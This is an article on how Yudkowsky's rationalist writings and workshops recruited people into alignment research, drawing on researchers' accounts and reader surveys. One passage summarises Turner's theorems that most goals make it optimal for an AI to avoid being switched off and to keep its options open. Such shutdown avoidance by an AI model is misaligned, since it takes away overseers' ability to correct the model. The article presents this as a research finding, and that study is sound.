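# How Rationalist Writings Drew People into Machine Learning and AI Alignment Research

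## The writings and their recruiting purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, has argued since the early 2000s that machines far more intelligent than people would probably be disastrous unless someone first works out how to give them safe goals. Between 2006 and 2015 he published several hundred essays, most of them on how to reason well, and a very long Harry Potter novel, all free online. Many of his readers were young and good at mathematics or programming, and some of them went on to work in AI. It is hard to establish how many would have done so anyway, or whether gaining these recruits made up for the writings' poor reputation among researchers already in the field.

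The field they entered is mostly machine learning (ML), the branch of AI behind today's chatbots, in which a program learns its behaviour from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Alignment research* is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Capabilities work* makes AI systems more powerful, whatever the motive of the person doing it. An *established ML researcher* is someone who already had a publishing or industry career in machine learning before meeting arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky was never an established ML researcher, and he did not attend high school or college. He writes on his personal website that he has no PhD and does not work in academia.

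### The institute, the essays, the site and the novel

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than any of these writings. Yudkowsky co-founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it kept that name until 2013. The "singularity" is, roughly, the point at which machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. The institute studied what Yudkowsky then called Friendly AI, a machine that can rewrite its own code and still keep goals that are good for people.

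According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, the essays go back to November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky among the contributors. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for about two years. He wrote in linked series, so readers came to call the essays the Sequences. In 2015 they came out as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, edited by Rob Bensinger. On its release, Bensinger described the book as hundreds of posts in twenty-six sequences and six volumes, with a style ranging from "lively textbook" to "riotous manifesto".

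The first volume explains what a belief is and how evidence should change it according to Bayes's theorem, a rule of probability. The second deals with self-deception, political tribalism and how groups turn into cults. The later volumes cover evolution and the meaning of words, then physics (with a long defence of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics), then ethics, and finally Yudkowsky's own early mistakes, with advice on forming groups.

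Very little of this is openly about AI. In the contents of the online edition, Yudkowsky's *Rationality: A-Z*, exactly one essay has "AI" in its title. Titles undercount, though. "Value is Fragile", for example, looks like moral philosophy and is a large part of the case for AI risk. Its thesis is that human values have many parts and that a future missing even a few of them may be worth almost nothing. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave an example in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a meeting with a charity evaluator and two scientists: if an AI gets everything right except consciousness, the result has none of the value, not 99 per cent of it. (Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

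Yudkowsky's most direct argument about AI from those years was a debate with Hanson in late 2008 over how suddenly a self-improving machine could pull ahead of everyone else. MIRI published the debate as a separate book, credited to Hanson and Yudkowsky, so a reader who starts at the beginning of *Rationality* can read far into it before learning what Yudkowsky wanted help with.

LessWrong opened in early March 2009. According to the EA Forum's article on LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded it as a discussion site with threads and voting, and used his Overcoming Bias essays as the first material. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. LessWrong's official subject was human rationality, and Yudkowsky kept AI off the site for the first two months. The people, blogs and organisations that grew up around LessWrong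 make up the rationalist community.

The novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), ran in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, who raises Harry on science, and Harry arrives at the school ready to run experiments on magic. Kris Yotam's wiki puts the novel at 122 chapters and over 660,000 words, and Fanlore, a wiki about fan fiction, reports that parts of it have been translated into fifteen languages. Its lessons cover cognitive science, philosophy and scientific method. AI plays no part in the plot, although while the story was still running, at least one LessWrong reader took its most powerful wizards for AIs in disguise and tried to work out the ending from Yudkowsky's views on AI.

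### Training readers before recruiting them

Yudkowsky was open about wanting recruits. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), a LessWrong post, he described a "not-so-hidden agenda": many causes gain when more people reason well, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see their point. His own institute was an extreme case. After "years of bogging down" he had given up on the direct route and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". (A programmer recurses by setting a task aside to deal first with a smaller one that it depends on.)

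He had been blunter in February 2009, shortly before LessWrong opened, when he told his readers that one of his simpler ulterior motives was to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. He used "rationalists" to mean people who can "shut up and multiply", or trust the arithmetic about how much is at stake over their gut feeling. This is strong evidence of his intention, because he wrote it at the time and to the people he hoped to recruit.

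In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, Yudkowsky explained why his argument about AI needed readers with special training. He said that saving the world through AI research cannot compete with a Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens unless the audience knows some psychology and economics. Readers need to know about scope insensitivity, which leads people to pay about as much to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand, and the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by how warmly one feels about it. They also need the idea of marginal expected utility, the good that one more dollar or hour would do on average, because by that measure a huge problem that almost nobody is working on can beat a popular one. Since the case for AI research depended on this reasoning rather than on emotional appeal, he went back and taught it.

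One LessWrong commenter later complained that Yudkowsky's thought experiments about minds and ethics did little more than expose readers' prior opinions, which people either shared or didn't. If that is even partly right, the essays selected like-minded readers as much as they trained them, and some of the rationalists they supposedly "created" already partly shared that outlook before reading them.

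The plan also had many steps, which Yudkowsky listed in reverse order. The project has to finish the code before switching on a Friendly AI, develop the theory before writing the code, and recruit theorists before developing the theory. To recruit them, it needs a regular flow of money and mathematically gifted people who accept, at gut level, that minds are part of nature. Both depend on the project getting attention, so his list ended with people handing out flyers.

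Yudkowsky's interest in mathematicians followed from the problem he was working on. An AI that rewrites itself ought to check that the new version will keep the old goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. If the AI checks this by mathematical proof, Löb's theorem creates a difficulty. Under the theorem, if a proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So an AI that reasons this way has no obvious grounds for trusting a successor that reasons the same way, or even for trusting itself. Yudkowsky told Baez that he did not know how to solve this problem and might need to study mathematics for at least a year before he went on.

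Some readers thought Yudkowsky was wrong to put theory first. A commenter, Kennaway, replied to the February 2009 post that anyone with concrete ideas for a strong AI should start coding at once and worry about Friendliness only if the program worked well enough to make it a serious question. Kennaway thought that starting with theory meant swapping a hard problem for an easy one. Yudkowsky answered that plenty of AI researchers had already tried writing something to see whether it worked, without getting human-level intelligence. Kennaway's comment has held up better as a forecast of how AI would advance, since the strong systems of the 2020s came out of large experiments with rather little theory behind them. That doesn't settle whether it was safe to build them this way, which was the question Yudkowsky cared about.

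### Whose site was LessWrong?

Yudkowsky knew that if he talked about AI all the time, his writing on rationality would look like bait. His rule was that a person with an ulterior motive must still serve the stated purpose faithfully, for its own sake. He had already fallen short of that rule, and he apologised to his blog readers for several months of writing too much about the singularity. He said this was because he was finally saying things that had been building up in him for years.

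He therefore banned discussion of AI for two months, to restore the balance and to keep a forum for a general audience from narrowing until it disappeared. He also thought that Friendly AI was bad for people's morale, because preliminary work seemed too dull to bother with next to the thrill of building the final machine. After the ban, AI was to be one cause among several, and users were to vote down anyone who kept steering conversations towards a pet cause. He expected this to be enough to recruit a fraction of the rationalists, and the others were free to go elsewhere. In the *Common Interest* post he imagined atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana sending their supporters to the same teaching material, with each group gaining a little from the others' efforts.

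Commenters on the February post wanted different things. One, who had been reading for two months, had come for the AI material and begged him to bring it back. Another thought he could stop promoting the idea altogether, since he needed only one future billionaire among his readers. A third, writing after LessWrong had launched, wanted the site separated from the institute. This commenter did not mind the institute's posts, comparing them to Wikipedia's fundraising banners, but thought a community blog for refining human rationality was a superb mission by itself.

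A reply proposed the opposite remedy, getting other causes to recruit there too, and asked why none had. The site had plenty of individuals with other interests, but its only organised cause was Yudkowsky's institute, although he had repeatedly said that others would be welcome. If the institute was the only organised cause, a reader who left LessWrong wanting to do something about the world had one obvious place to go.

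### Yudkowsky on whether it worked

At first, Eliezer Yudkowsky was pleased. He told John Baez in 2011 that the Singularity Institute had been growing faster, and attracting more interesting people, since he started explaining the basics.

He was less sure that the essays had made anyone better at thinking. In *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an imaginary conversation with his earlier self, the Yudkowsky of 2010 worries that two years of blogging have not passed on nearly enough real skill. He argues that because fiction conveys experiences as well as nonfiction conveys facts, a story told from inside the head of someone trying to be rational might do what the essays could not. This rationale may owe something to hindsight, since Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew that HPMOR was a hit. The first reason his earlier self gives for writing the novel is that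 a nonfiction book was going slowly and he wanted to see whether he could still write fast. The novel did bring people in. Yudkowsky mentions a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad who came to several MIRI workshops because of it. When MIRI asked nearly all its donors of more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute, four named HPMOR.

Yudkowsky gave his harshest verdict on the Sequences in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He now said he had written them first and foremost to replace himself. His health was poor, and he assumed that about ten people had only just missed becoming him, so he wrote them an instruction manual. He told Patel that the replacements he had hoped for "are not really here."

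Producing another Yudkowsky is a very demanding test, and the Sequences could have failed it and still sent many people into ordinary research jobs. Yudkowsky's memory of the aim may also have narrowed with time. In 2009 he wrote of many different motives, and elsewhere in the interview he recalled having two projects in 2008, one on AI and the other on improving how civilisation reasons in general.

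In the preface to *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that his second-largest mistake had been to neglect everyday life and aim the posts at people who would solve "big, difficult, important problems". His largest was failing to see that the hard part of learning to think this way is practising it, and he had supplied only theory. He added that another organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, was now working to fix this.

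### Workshops and camps

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of the recruiting problem. A *New York Times* article quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces it to 2011, when Anna Salamon of MIRI volunteered to find out why people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and to do something about it. After some trial "minicamps", CFAR settled on retreats of four and a half days, with about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. Guests took classes on reasoning techniques and spent long stretches applying them to their own problems.

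At an October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Yudkowsky said that MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and leave community growth to CFAR as far as possible. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said the two ways to get more people were to interest mathematicians or to go after academics in machine learning. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Yudkowsky had doubts about the academics because people who proposed schemes for a Friendly AI hardly ever went on to attack their own schemes as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought this would change once good researchers took the subject seriously, and Steinhardt said his own adviser yelled at him for the same failing.

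In CFAR's fundraising post of December 2025, Salamon was frank about what the organisation had been for. She wrote that about 1,900 people had attended its longer programmes, and that some moved to the San Francisco area or elsewhere to work at MIRI or help found other organisations. Most donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. She admits that she therefore thought the guests most worth inviting back were likely donors and organisers, and those with the mathematics or computer science for AI safety work who also thought in "MIRI-ish ways". She now regrets this, and says that she and her colleagues too often set out to do something *to* their guests without listening to them. Salamon was in charge of CFAR and was asking for money on the grounds that it had changed, so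 she may be a little hard on the old CFAR, but her account agrees with what outsiders saw.

Some programmes recruited openly. In July 2015 CFAR ran a three-week MIRI Summer Fellows programme. Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR's management but understood that the programme had been relatively successful at finding staff for MIRI. In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI began running workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which mixed CFAR-style classes with discussion of the technical problems. They held eight in the first year. CFAR became largely inactive in 2020. It restarted with two pilot workshops, the first in November 2025, and scheduled another for autumn 2026.

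The camps for teenagers started almost as early. CFAR held the first Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) in Berkeley in August 2012, free and open to high school students. According to SPARC's 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, it now takes about 30 students gifted in mathematics and science for ten days and teaches them estimation, causal inference and a safety-oriented course on AI. Three of that year's students had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. ESPR, a European offshoot, separated from CFAR in 2019 and had received $510,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's page about it. FABRIC, the team behind ESPR, also runs a sister camp on AI and reasoning for ages 16 to 21, and posted its call for 2026 applicants on LessWrong.

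## How reading led to a research career: researchers' own accounts

The workshops and camps took a few dozen people at a time, and most readers of the Sequences or HPMOR never went to one. Some readers who later became alignment researchers have described how it happened, and their accounts follow much the same steps. A person comes across the novel or a blog post, reads the essays, and comes to believe that advanced AI could be a disaster. They study mathematics or machine learning for months or years, then need a grant, a PhD place or a job to fund their work.

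The writings might introduce a reader to the subject, change what the reader wants to do in life, or lead to friends, advisers and funders. It helps to distinguish these effects, because someone can first hear about AI risk through Harry Potter fan fiction but change careers because of another author's book.

### Alex Turner, from HPMOR to a grant

Alex Turner's case is unusually well documented because he was posting on LessWrong while it happened. He began a doctorate in computer science in autumn 2016 and came across HPMOR around then or soon after. Roughly a year later, posting as TurnTrout, he told LessWrong that he had gone from the novel to the Sequences and then to writing on alignment, including "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. By then Turner thought alignment was a serious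 problem. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, then convinced him that it was "basically The Problem".

Turner did not neatly separate Yudkowsky's role in introducing him to the topic from Bostrom's in changing his aims. In comments from the same period, he said that if someone had given him *Superintelligence* a year earlier, he would probably have got stuck on all the words he didn't know. He had already read a good deal about AI risk, and he thought the book worked because it kept him thinking about the problem for a long time. He found it hard to imagine anyone reading it without any background and ending in the same state of mind, though he allowed that he might be generalising too much from himself.

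The novel got Turner to read at all. He was not a regular reader then, and he found the Sequences opaque at first. He was drawn in by the thought that his own mind might work as clearly as Harry's. He later had a set of HPMOR volumes printed for his younger brother, who was about to start college.

Turner wrote these comments before he worked on alignment, which makes them better evidence than most career stories, which people tell in hindsight. He corrected another commenter by writing, "I'm not yet working on alignment."

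His university also taught nothing on AI safety, and the two professors he spoke to who were interested in AI both dismissed alignment work. He planned to spend his free time on MIRI's reading list. He had not written to anyone in the field, because he assumed people like Yudkowsky got plenty of eager emails and would take him for an annoying person who hadn't done the reading.

So Turner worked through mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, where he asked other users what to study next. In 2018 he had the chance to intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. At the end of his doctorate, he remembered thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss the internship. That thought gave him the courage to find a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, regardless of the effect on his funding.

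In early 2019, as a third-year student living on a teaching assistantship, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants on behalf of effective altruists. He wanted to teach less and spend more time on alignment, and the fund awarded him $30,000. The fund manager who recommended him thought his research topic was very unlikely to bring concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and various researchers the manager had spoken to agreed. But others in the field were excited about the work, and the manager would not have recommended the grant otherwise.

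The manager liked Turner's approach. Turner had reviewed many textbooks in public, asked for criticism early, and started on open problems long before finishing the mathematics usually recommended as preparation. LessWrong had in effect served as his portfolio, and a student in Oregon with no publications in the field probably could not have shown a funder the same things another way. Through the writings, or at least the site that grew out of them, Turner gained contacts and money as well as ideas.

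### What Turner did with it

The topic was how to measure an AI's impact on the world. A robot told to clean a room as fast as possible might break a vase on the way, and it is hard to list everything it must not do. Turner hoped to find one general penalty for actions that are a "big deal", so that even a machine with badly specified orders would be fairly safe. He proposed that impact is a change in what an agent is able to get from the world, whereas earlier researchers had measured it as change in the state of the world. A bomb that goes off in an empty desert has a large impact by the earlier measure because it moves a lot of sand, but a small one by Turner's because it hardly matters to anyone.

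Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of randomly generated goals besides its real one and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Pushing a crate permanently into a corner makes many of those goals unachievable, so the method penalises it even without a specific rule about crates. Turner tested this in tiny grid worlds, and in 2020 he showed that it also worked in a larger and more chaotic game. The AI had to destroy red dots, and it left fragile green patterns alone without any explicit penalty for touching them.

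He then took up an older claim about AI risk: that most goals give a machine reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because it can do little otherwise. Turner thought it should be possible to prove something like this. He defined the power that an agent has in a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a score to every state. V\* is the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from *s* onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent gets no matter what it does next. E is an average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps results comparable for different values of γ. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state if it could do well at many different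 goals from there.

With this definition, Turner proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, an agent might be able to end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards for all four are drawn at random from the same distribution, being switched off has the highest reward only a quarter of the time. For the other three quarters of reward functions, the best plan avoids being switched off.

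NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave this work a spotlight talk in 2021, while Turner was a student at Oregon State University. AXRP (2021), a podcast on research into risks from AI, interviewed him about both projects and named Prasad Tadepalli as his adviser. He finished his doctorate in 2022 with two NeurIPS spotlights and a thesis containing 281 theorems, then took a research post at CHAI.

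Turner has mixed views of this work. In October 2024, he wrote that the impact work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected such AI to come from robots and simulated games, but it came from systems that learn language, and a robot that understands language is unlikely to infer that its owner wants a clean floor even if that means breaking the vases. He was more critical of the theorems about power, and sometimes fantasises about retracting the 2021 paper because it treats reward as the agent's goal. In practice, reward is a signal that adjusts a system during training, and the trained system may have a different goal or no particular goal. He traced the mistake to a "brash, loud confusion" that he thinks was typical of LessWrong around 2018.

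People who come to research through rationalist writings can also absorb mistaken assumptions from them, a drawback that is easy to miss. Turner found a problem and an audience on LessWrong, but by his own account he also picked up a wrong assumption there that ran through several years of his work.

In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope developed "shard theory", which describes people and AIs as having many goals that become active in particular situations, whereas older arguments about AI risk assume one fixed goal. At the end of that year Turner gave up theory for experiments, partly because he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Another alignment researcher, Andrew Critch, had told him that he could win people over by doing something they can't do and letting them ask how.

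Turner was studying a network that moved a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Within weeks, he found that subtracting one pattern, the "cheese vector", from the network's internal activity made the mouse ignore the cheese. He and his team then used a similar method on a language model, GPT-2-XL. They took the model's internal activity on the word "Love", subtracted its activity on "Hate", and added the difference while the model was writing, which made the text more positive. Other researchers had coined the term "steering vector" in 2022, but Turner did much to popularise the technique, and dozens of papers followed. He and a colleague later tried to use it to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini, but failed.

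Turner joined Google DeepMind in November 2023. His work there included consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a prompt the same way whether or not the prompt contains text that invites flattery or a trick for getting round the model's safety rules. He has also supervised newcomers to alignment research since early 2023 through MATS, a mentoring programme.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that Google had signed a Pentagon deal with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, after he had spent months trying to stop it. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. In October, he told a summit that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at one in three, which he called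 an intuitive judgement (*Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, EconoTimes, 2026).

Earlier in the year, Turner had written on his LessWrong profile that he didn't use the site much any more. He still posted the resignation essay there, and wrote in a preface that his most cherished memories of the community were of people "honoring defiance in pursuit of goodness". Nearly ten years after he found the novel, the community still mattered to him, although he had dropped many of the ideas he learned from it.

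### Nate Soares and the three false starts

Nate Soares came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing three times before it had any effect on him. Soares was a 23-year-old software engineer at Google when he introduced himself on LessWrong in 2013. In 2008 he had read through Yudkowsky's posts on quantum physics and moved on. In 2010 he read HPMOR, followed its links to LessWrong, and then forgot about the site. In early 2012 he found the physics posts again, felt a strong sense of déjà vu, and again moved on. Late that year he finally read the Sequences.

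In *On saving the world*, Soares writes that he decided as a teenager to save the world and planned to do it by redesigning government. He soon found that people got lost several steps before the interesting part of his argument. So he started a book on small political reforms and a website to put readers in a more rational frame of mind, hoping they would later be able to follow the rest. While researching the website, he kept finding LessWrong posts that said what he was trying to say, but better.

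Yudkowsky had done much the same for his own cause, and Soares eventually recognised the method in the essays' long detours. Until then, it had not occurred to Soares that Yudkowsky might also "have some grand agenda", let alone one more urgent than his own. He said that reaching the argument about AI was like having ten years' worth of wind knocked out of him. He had taken AI courses and thought human-level machines were centuries away.

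Nate Soares had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky and knew he was biased towards Yudkowsky's view of it. He also didn't want to take up the second big problem he met just because it was bigger than his first. So he spent months reading and checking, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions. He started giving the institute money and studying mathematics, and went to one of its workshops that December. Eighteen months later, he introduced himself to effective altruists as its new executive director in *I am Nate Soares AMA*.

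Of all these accounts, Soares's fits Yudkowsky's recruiting plan best. The essays introduced him to the problem and changed his life's goal, and Yudkowsky's institute then gave him a place to work. His account also shows that the plan needed a particular kind of reader, and few people who opened the Sequences can have been as ready for them as he was. He was already looking for the most important problem in the world, believed that the people in charge were not handling it, and had independently begun writing a guide to clear thinking.

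### Where readers get stuck

Turner and Soares both nearly stopped early on. The novel is easy to read for fun and then put down, as Soares did, and the essays are long. Even LessWrong's standard welcome message, which recommended the main sequences to everyone, said they looked daunting.

Others read the arguments and can't decide what to make of them. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a rare personal account of this, by a data scientist who belonged to a local effective altruism career club. In 2022 the data scientist asked friends there why anyone believed safe AI could be built at all. One friend took this to mean that humanity was finished and nobody could do anything about it. The data scientist didn't think that, but couldn't explain the actual view "to my friends, or to anyone". It didn't feel like ordinary disagreement either. Someone with the right skills can stall at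 this point for years without rejecting the argument.

Even people who accept the argument may not act on it. In 2017 or 2018 Turner discussed a complaint on LessWrong that newcomers kept turning up to help with AI safety, found that helping was not easy, and went back to their lives. He suggested warning them in advance how hard it would be, since employers who do this keep more of their recruits. He also wanted small groups to meet for half an hour a week and set each other goals. The objection was that the field needed self-starters, and that anyone else would be an obligation to a mentor rather than an ally. Turner agreed that self-starting was necessary, but doubted that even self-starters could stay motivated indefinitely when faced with a lot of unfamiliar mathematics. He himself had become serious only when his worry overcame his doubt that he could do anything.

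Ample funding for AI safety can also give people less reason to change what they do. One effective altruist who came to support AI safety was ready to donate, but so were many others, and little of the obvious work still lacked funding. This person didn't expect to be more useful in direct work and continued community-building.

People who do start studying have no obvious point at which to stop. Turner spent years trying to catch up with people like Yudkowsky, and learned topology and analysis partly because he felt obliged to know as much as they did. If a prominent person wrote something confusing, he assumed he had misread it. In 2019 Daniel Filan, a fellow researcher who later interviewed him for AXRP, advised him to write out a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner put it off and went back to proving theorems, which felt more comfortable.

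Advice not to defer can also do harm. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, kept hearing as a newcomer that he had to form his own view of AI risk and not simply trust cleverer people. He wrote in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that the way he took this advice left him paralysed with uncertainty and almost made him give up on the field. Turner deferred too much and Nanda worried too much about deferring, both because they had entered a small field where a few people had set the terms of the argument.

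Readers who wanted a research career also had to get a post. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a researcher at DeepMind, advised taking a degree in computer science and mathematics, choosing the harder courses, and publishing at least one paper before applying for a PhD. The next steps were to find a supervisor with plenty of time, meet future colleagues at the main conferences, and get hired. Reading LessWrong is no substitute for a supervisor, and a student whose professors think alignment is silly may not find one. Turner solved this problem by changing advisers. It presumably helped that Stuart Russell led CHAI, where Turner was an intern. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and was for many years almost the only famous academic to take the risk from AI seriously.

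### Researchers who came another way

Leike also began by reading. He told the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technology, that he became interested in advanced AI and its safety around 2012, when he was doing a master's degree, wondering what to do with his career, and "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". Yudkowsky and people around him wrote a good part of the online material on that subject at the time, so Leike may well have read some of their work. But he didn't name it there, so he shouldn't be counted among the people it drew into the field.

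The influence he did name was an academic one, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of a completely general artificial agent. He went on to do his PhD under Hutter. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation from the effective altruism movement, he then did a short postdoc at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, joined DeepMind, and became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021.

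Leike's best-known early work also differed from the mathematics that Yudkowsky was recruiting for. With colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, he taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. One network learned to predict the person's choices, and a second learned to move the robot in ways that the first would score highly. This kind of training later became a standard part of building chatbots. Leike pointed out at the time that if people stopped giving feedback while the robot was still learning, it would drift into movements that the first network had never seen and for which its scores were unreliable. Leike, who had a conventional academic training, was therefore working on the same basic worry as Yudkowsky.

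Nanda's decision seems to have depended on meeting people. According to 80,000 Hours, he had been reading about AI catastrophe for years by the end of his mathematics degree at Cambridge, and was choosing between a master's and quantitative finance, where he had enjoyed his internships. He wanted to reduce the risk eventually but didn't know how, or whether he really wanted to spend his career on it. A call with the organisation's advisers led to introductions to working safety researchers, and he began to think about the subject much more concretely. His reading had given him the topic and part of the motive, but it had not led him to plan a career in the field. 80,000 Hours has an interest in telling the story this way, since it runs the calls. But Turner's experience with his professors, like Nanda's introductions, suggests that a convinced reader who knows nobody in the field can go a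 long time without entering it.

Chris Olah, who also studies the insides of neural networks, faced the obstacle of having no degree. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he describes winning a Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to work on ambitious projects. The adults in his life had not been supportive, but they "totally came around" once someone gave him $100,000. This explains how he could afford an unusual career, but not how he came to care about safety. Olah and Turner were both outsiders, and the fellowship gave Olah roughly what LessWrong and the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner, which was money and a reason for other people to take him seriously.

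Location also affects how much a newcomer needs LessWrong for company. Turner was in Oregon, and college commitments kept him from at least one gathering he badly wanted to attend. Someone who can move to Berkeley today needs the site much less than he did. One office for safety researchers there, FAR Labs, can hold 120 people at a time, according to an interview the podcast Manifold did at the office.

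### How far to trust the stories

Soares told his story twice within about a year, and the versions differ. In the 2013 introduction, HPMOR helped bring him back to LessWrong. He heard that new chapters were out, remembered that the novel was linked to the site, and felt some nostalgia for the physics posts, though he wasn't sure exactly how everything had fallen into place. In the longer essay, he says he found LessWrong through research for his website and doesn't mention the novel in that explanation. Both versions can be true. But if the novel's role can shrink that much in a year, an interview fifteen years later is weak evidence of which blog post mattered to a researcher in 2010. One EA Forum commenter, more careful than most, wrote only that he had "probably" first heard an argument for AI risk in 2015, when he read both HPMOR and *Superintelligence*.

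These accounts were also written for particular audiences. Turner and Soares were writing on LessWrong, for readers who would like to hear that the site had changed someone's life, and 80,000 Hours reported that a call with the organization had been decisive in Nanda's career. People who write for a community naturally remember what it did for them, though this doesn't make their accounts false.

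Soares called his essay a "rationalist coming-of-age story", and such stories need a turning point. He acknowledged leaving things out, including a year in which he burned out, abandoned his whole plan and went abroad to recover. Turner came to distrust seeing his life as a story at all. In 2018 he had seen himself as the hero of an "upstart alignment researcher" story, and when he hurt his hands and couldn't type, he felt that he had fallen off the path and nothing would go right again. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda in an interview how he had done so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck" and thought this should be a much more common answer.

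The biggest gap in these accounts is that they leave out people who never wrote about their experience. Someone who read the Sequences, studied linear algebra for six months and then took a job in insurance has little reason to post about it. Interview studies of the field miss these people too. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and acknowledged a selection bias, since all of them already accepted to some degree that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the study also lacks the people closest to Yudkowsky. Even so, some of the experts thought the field had been too insular, had put people off with weird or extreme views, and had not done enough independent thinking. If they are right, an unknown number of capable people read the same material as Turner and decided not to enter the field.

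Several people have resigned publicly, but their cases don't fill the gap. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, had left and was warning that time might be running out. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a week earlier, partly because the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Like Turner, both left their employers but still held the belief, and the news rarely covers people who lost it or never quite had it.

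It is also hard to know what these readers would otherwise have done. Turner was already taking a doctorate in computer science and would probably have finished it on some other topic, perhaps in machine learning, so the writings changed his topic but not his field. The EA Forum commenter had always had a gut feeling that humanity would somehow go extinct, and the argument about AI mainly gave him a specific cause. The writings plausibly made a bigger difference for Soares, since without them he would most likely have kept writing software by day and working on how to redesign governments in the evening.

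## What surveys of readers and researchers show

Personal accounts come mostly from people who succeeded in the field. Surveys also reach some who did not. They measure both the share of the writings' readers who went on to work in AI and the share of people working on AI safety who had been readers, two figures that are easy to confuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people read the essays and 100 of them end up in AI safety. That is half of one per cent of readers, and someone who dropped in on a LessWrong meetup might never run into one. If the whole field has 250 people in it, though, the same 100 make up 40 per cent of the field, and a visitor to a safety team would meet former readers all the time. In general:

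share of workers who had been readers = share of readers who became workers × (number of readers ÷ number of workers)

Here there are 80 readers for every worker in the field, so the half a per cent of readers who work in it make up 40 per cent of its workers. Both figures are accurate, so critics of the writings can quote the first and admirers the second. Neither figure shows that reading made the difference, since some of the hundred readers who entered the field would have done so anyway.

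### LessWrong's readers in 2012

LessWrong has surveyed its users on and off since 2009. Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, ran the early surveys. His 2012 survey received 1,195 responses in 23 days. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents were men, the mean age was 27.8, and 40.7 per cent were students. Programming and other practical computer work was by far the most common field, at 29 per cent, followed by mathematics and engineering. Only 39 people, or 3.3 per cent, gave AI as their field.

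That 3.3 per cent is the closest thing to an early estimate of how many readers the writings drew into AI, though a rough one. Some of the 39 may have worked in AI before they saw LessWrong. The category also covered all AI work, so someone improving a search engine counted the same as someone studying Löb's theorem for alignment research. But four in ten respondents were still studying, so Alexander surveyed many people before they had started a career. Someone who ticked "student" at 20 in 2012 and joined a safety team in 2018 isn't counted in the figure.

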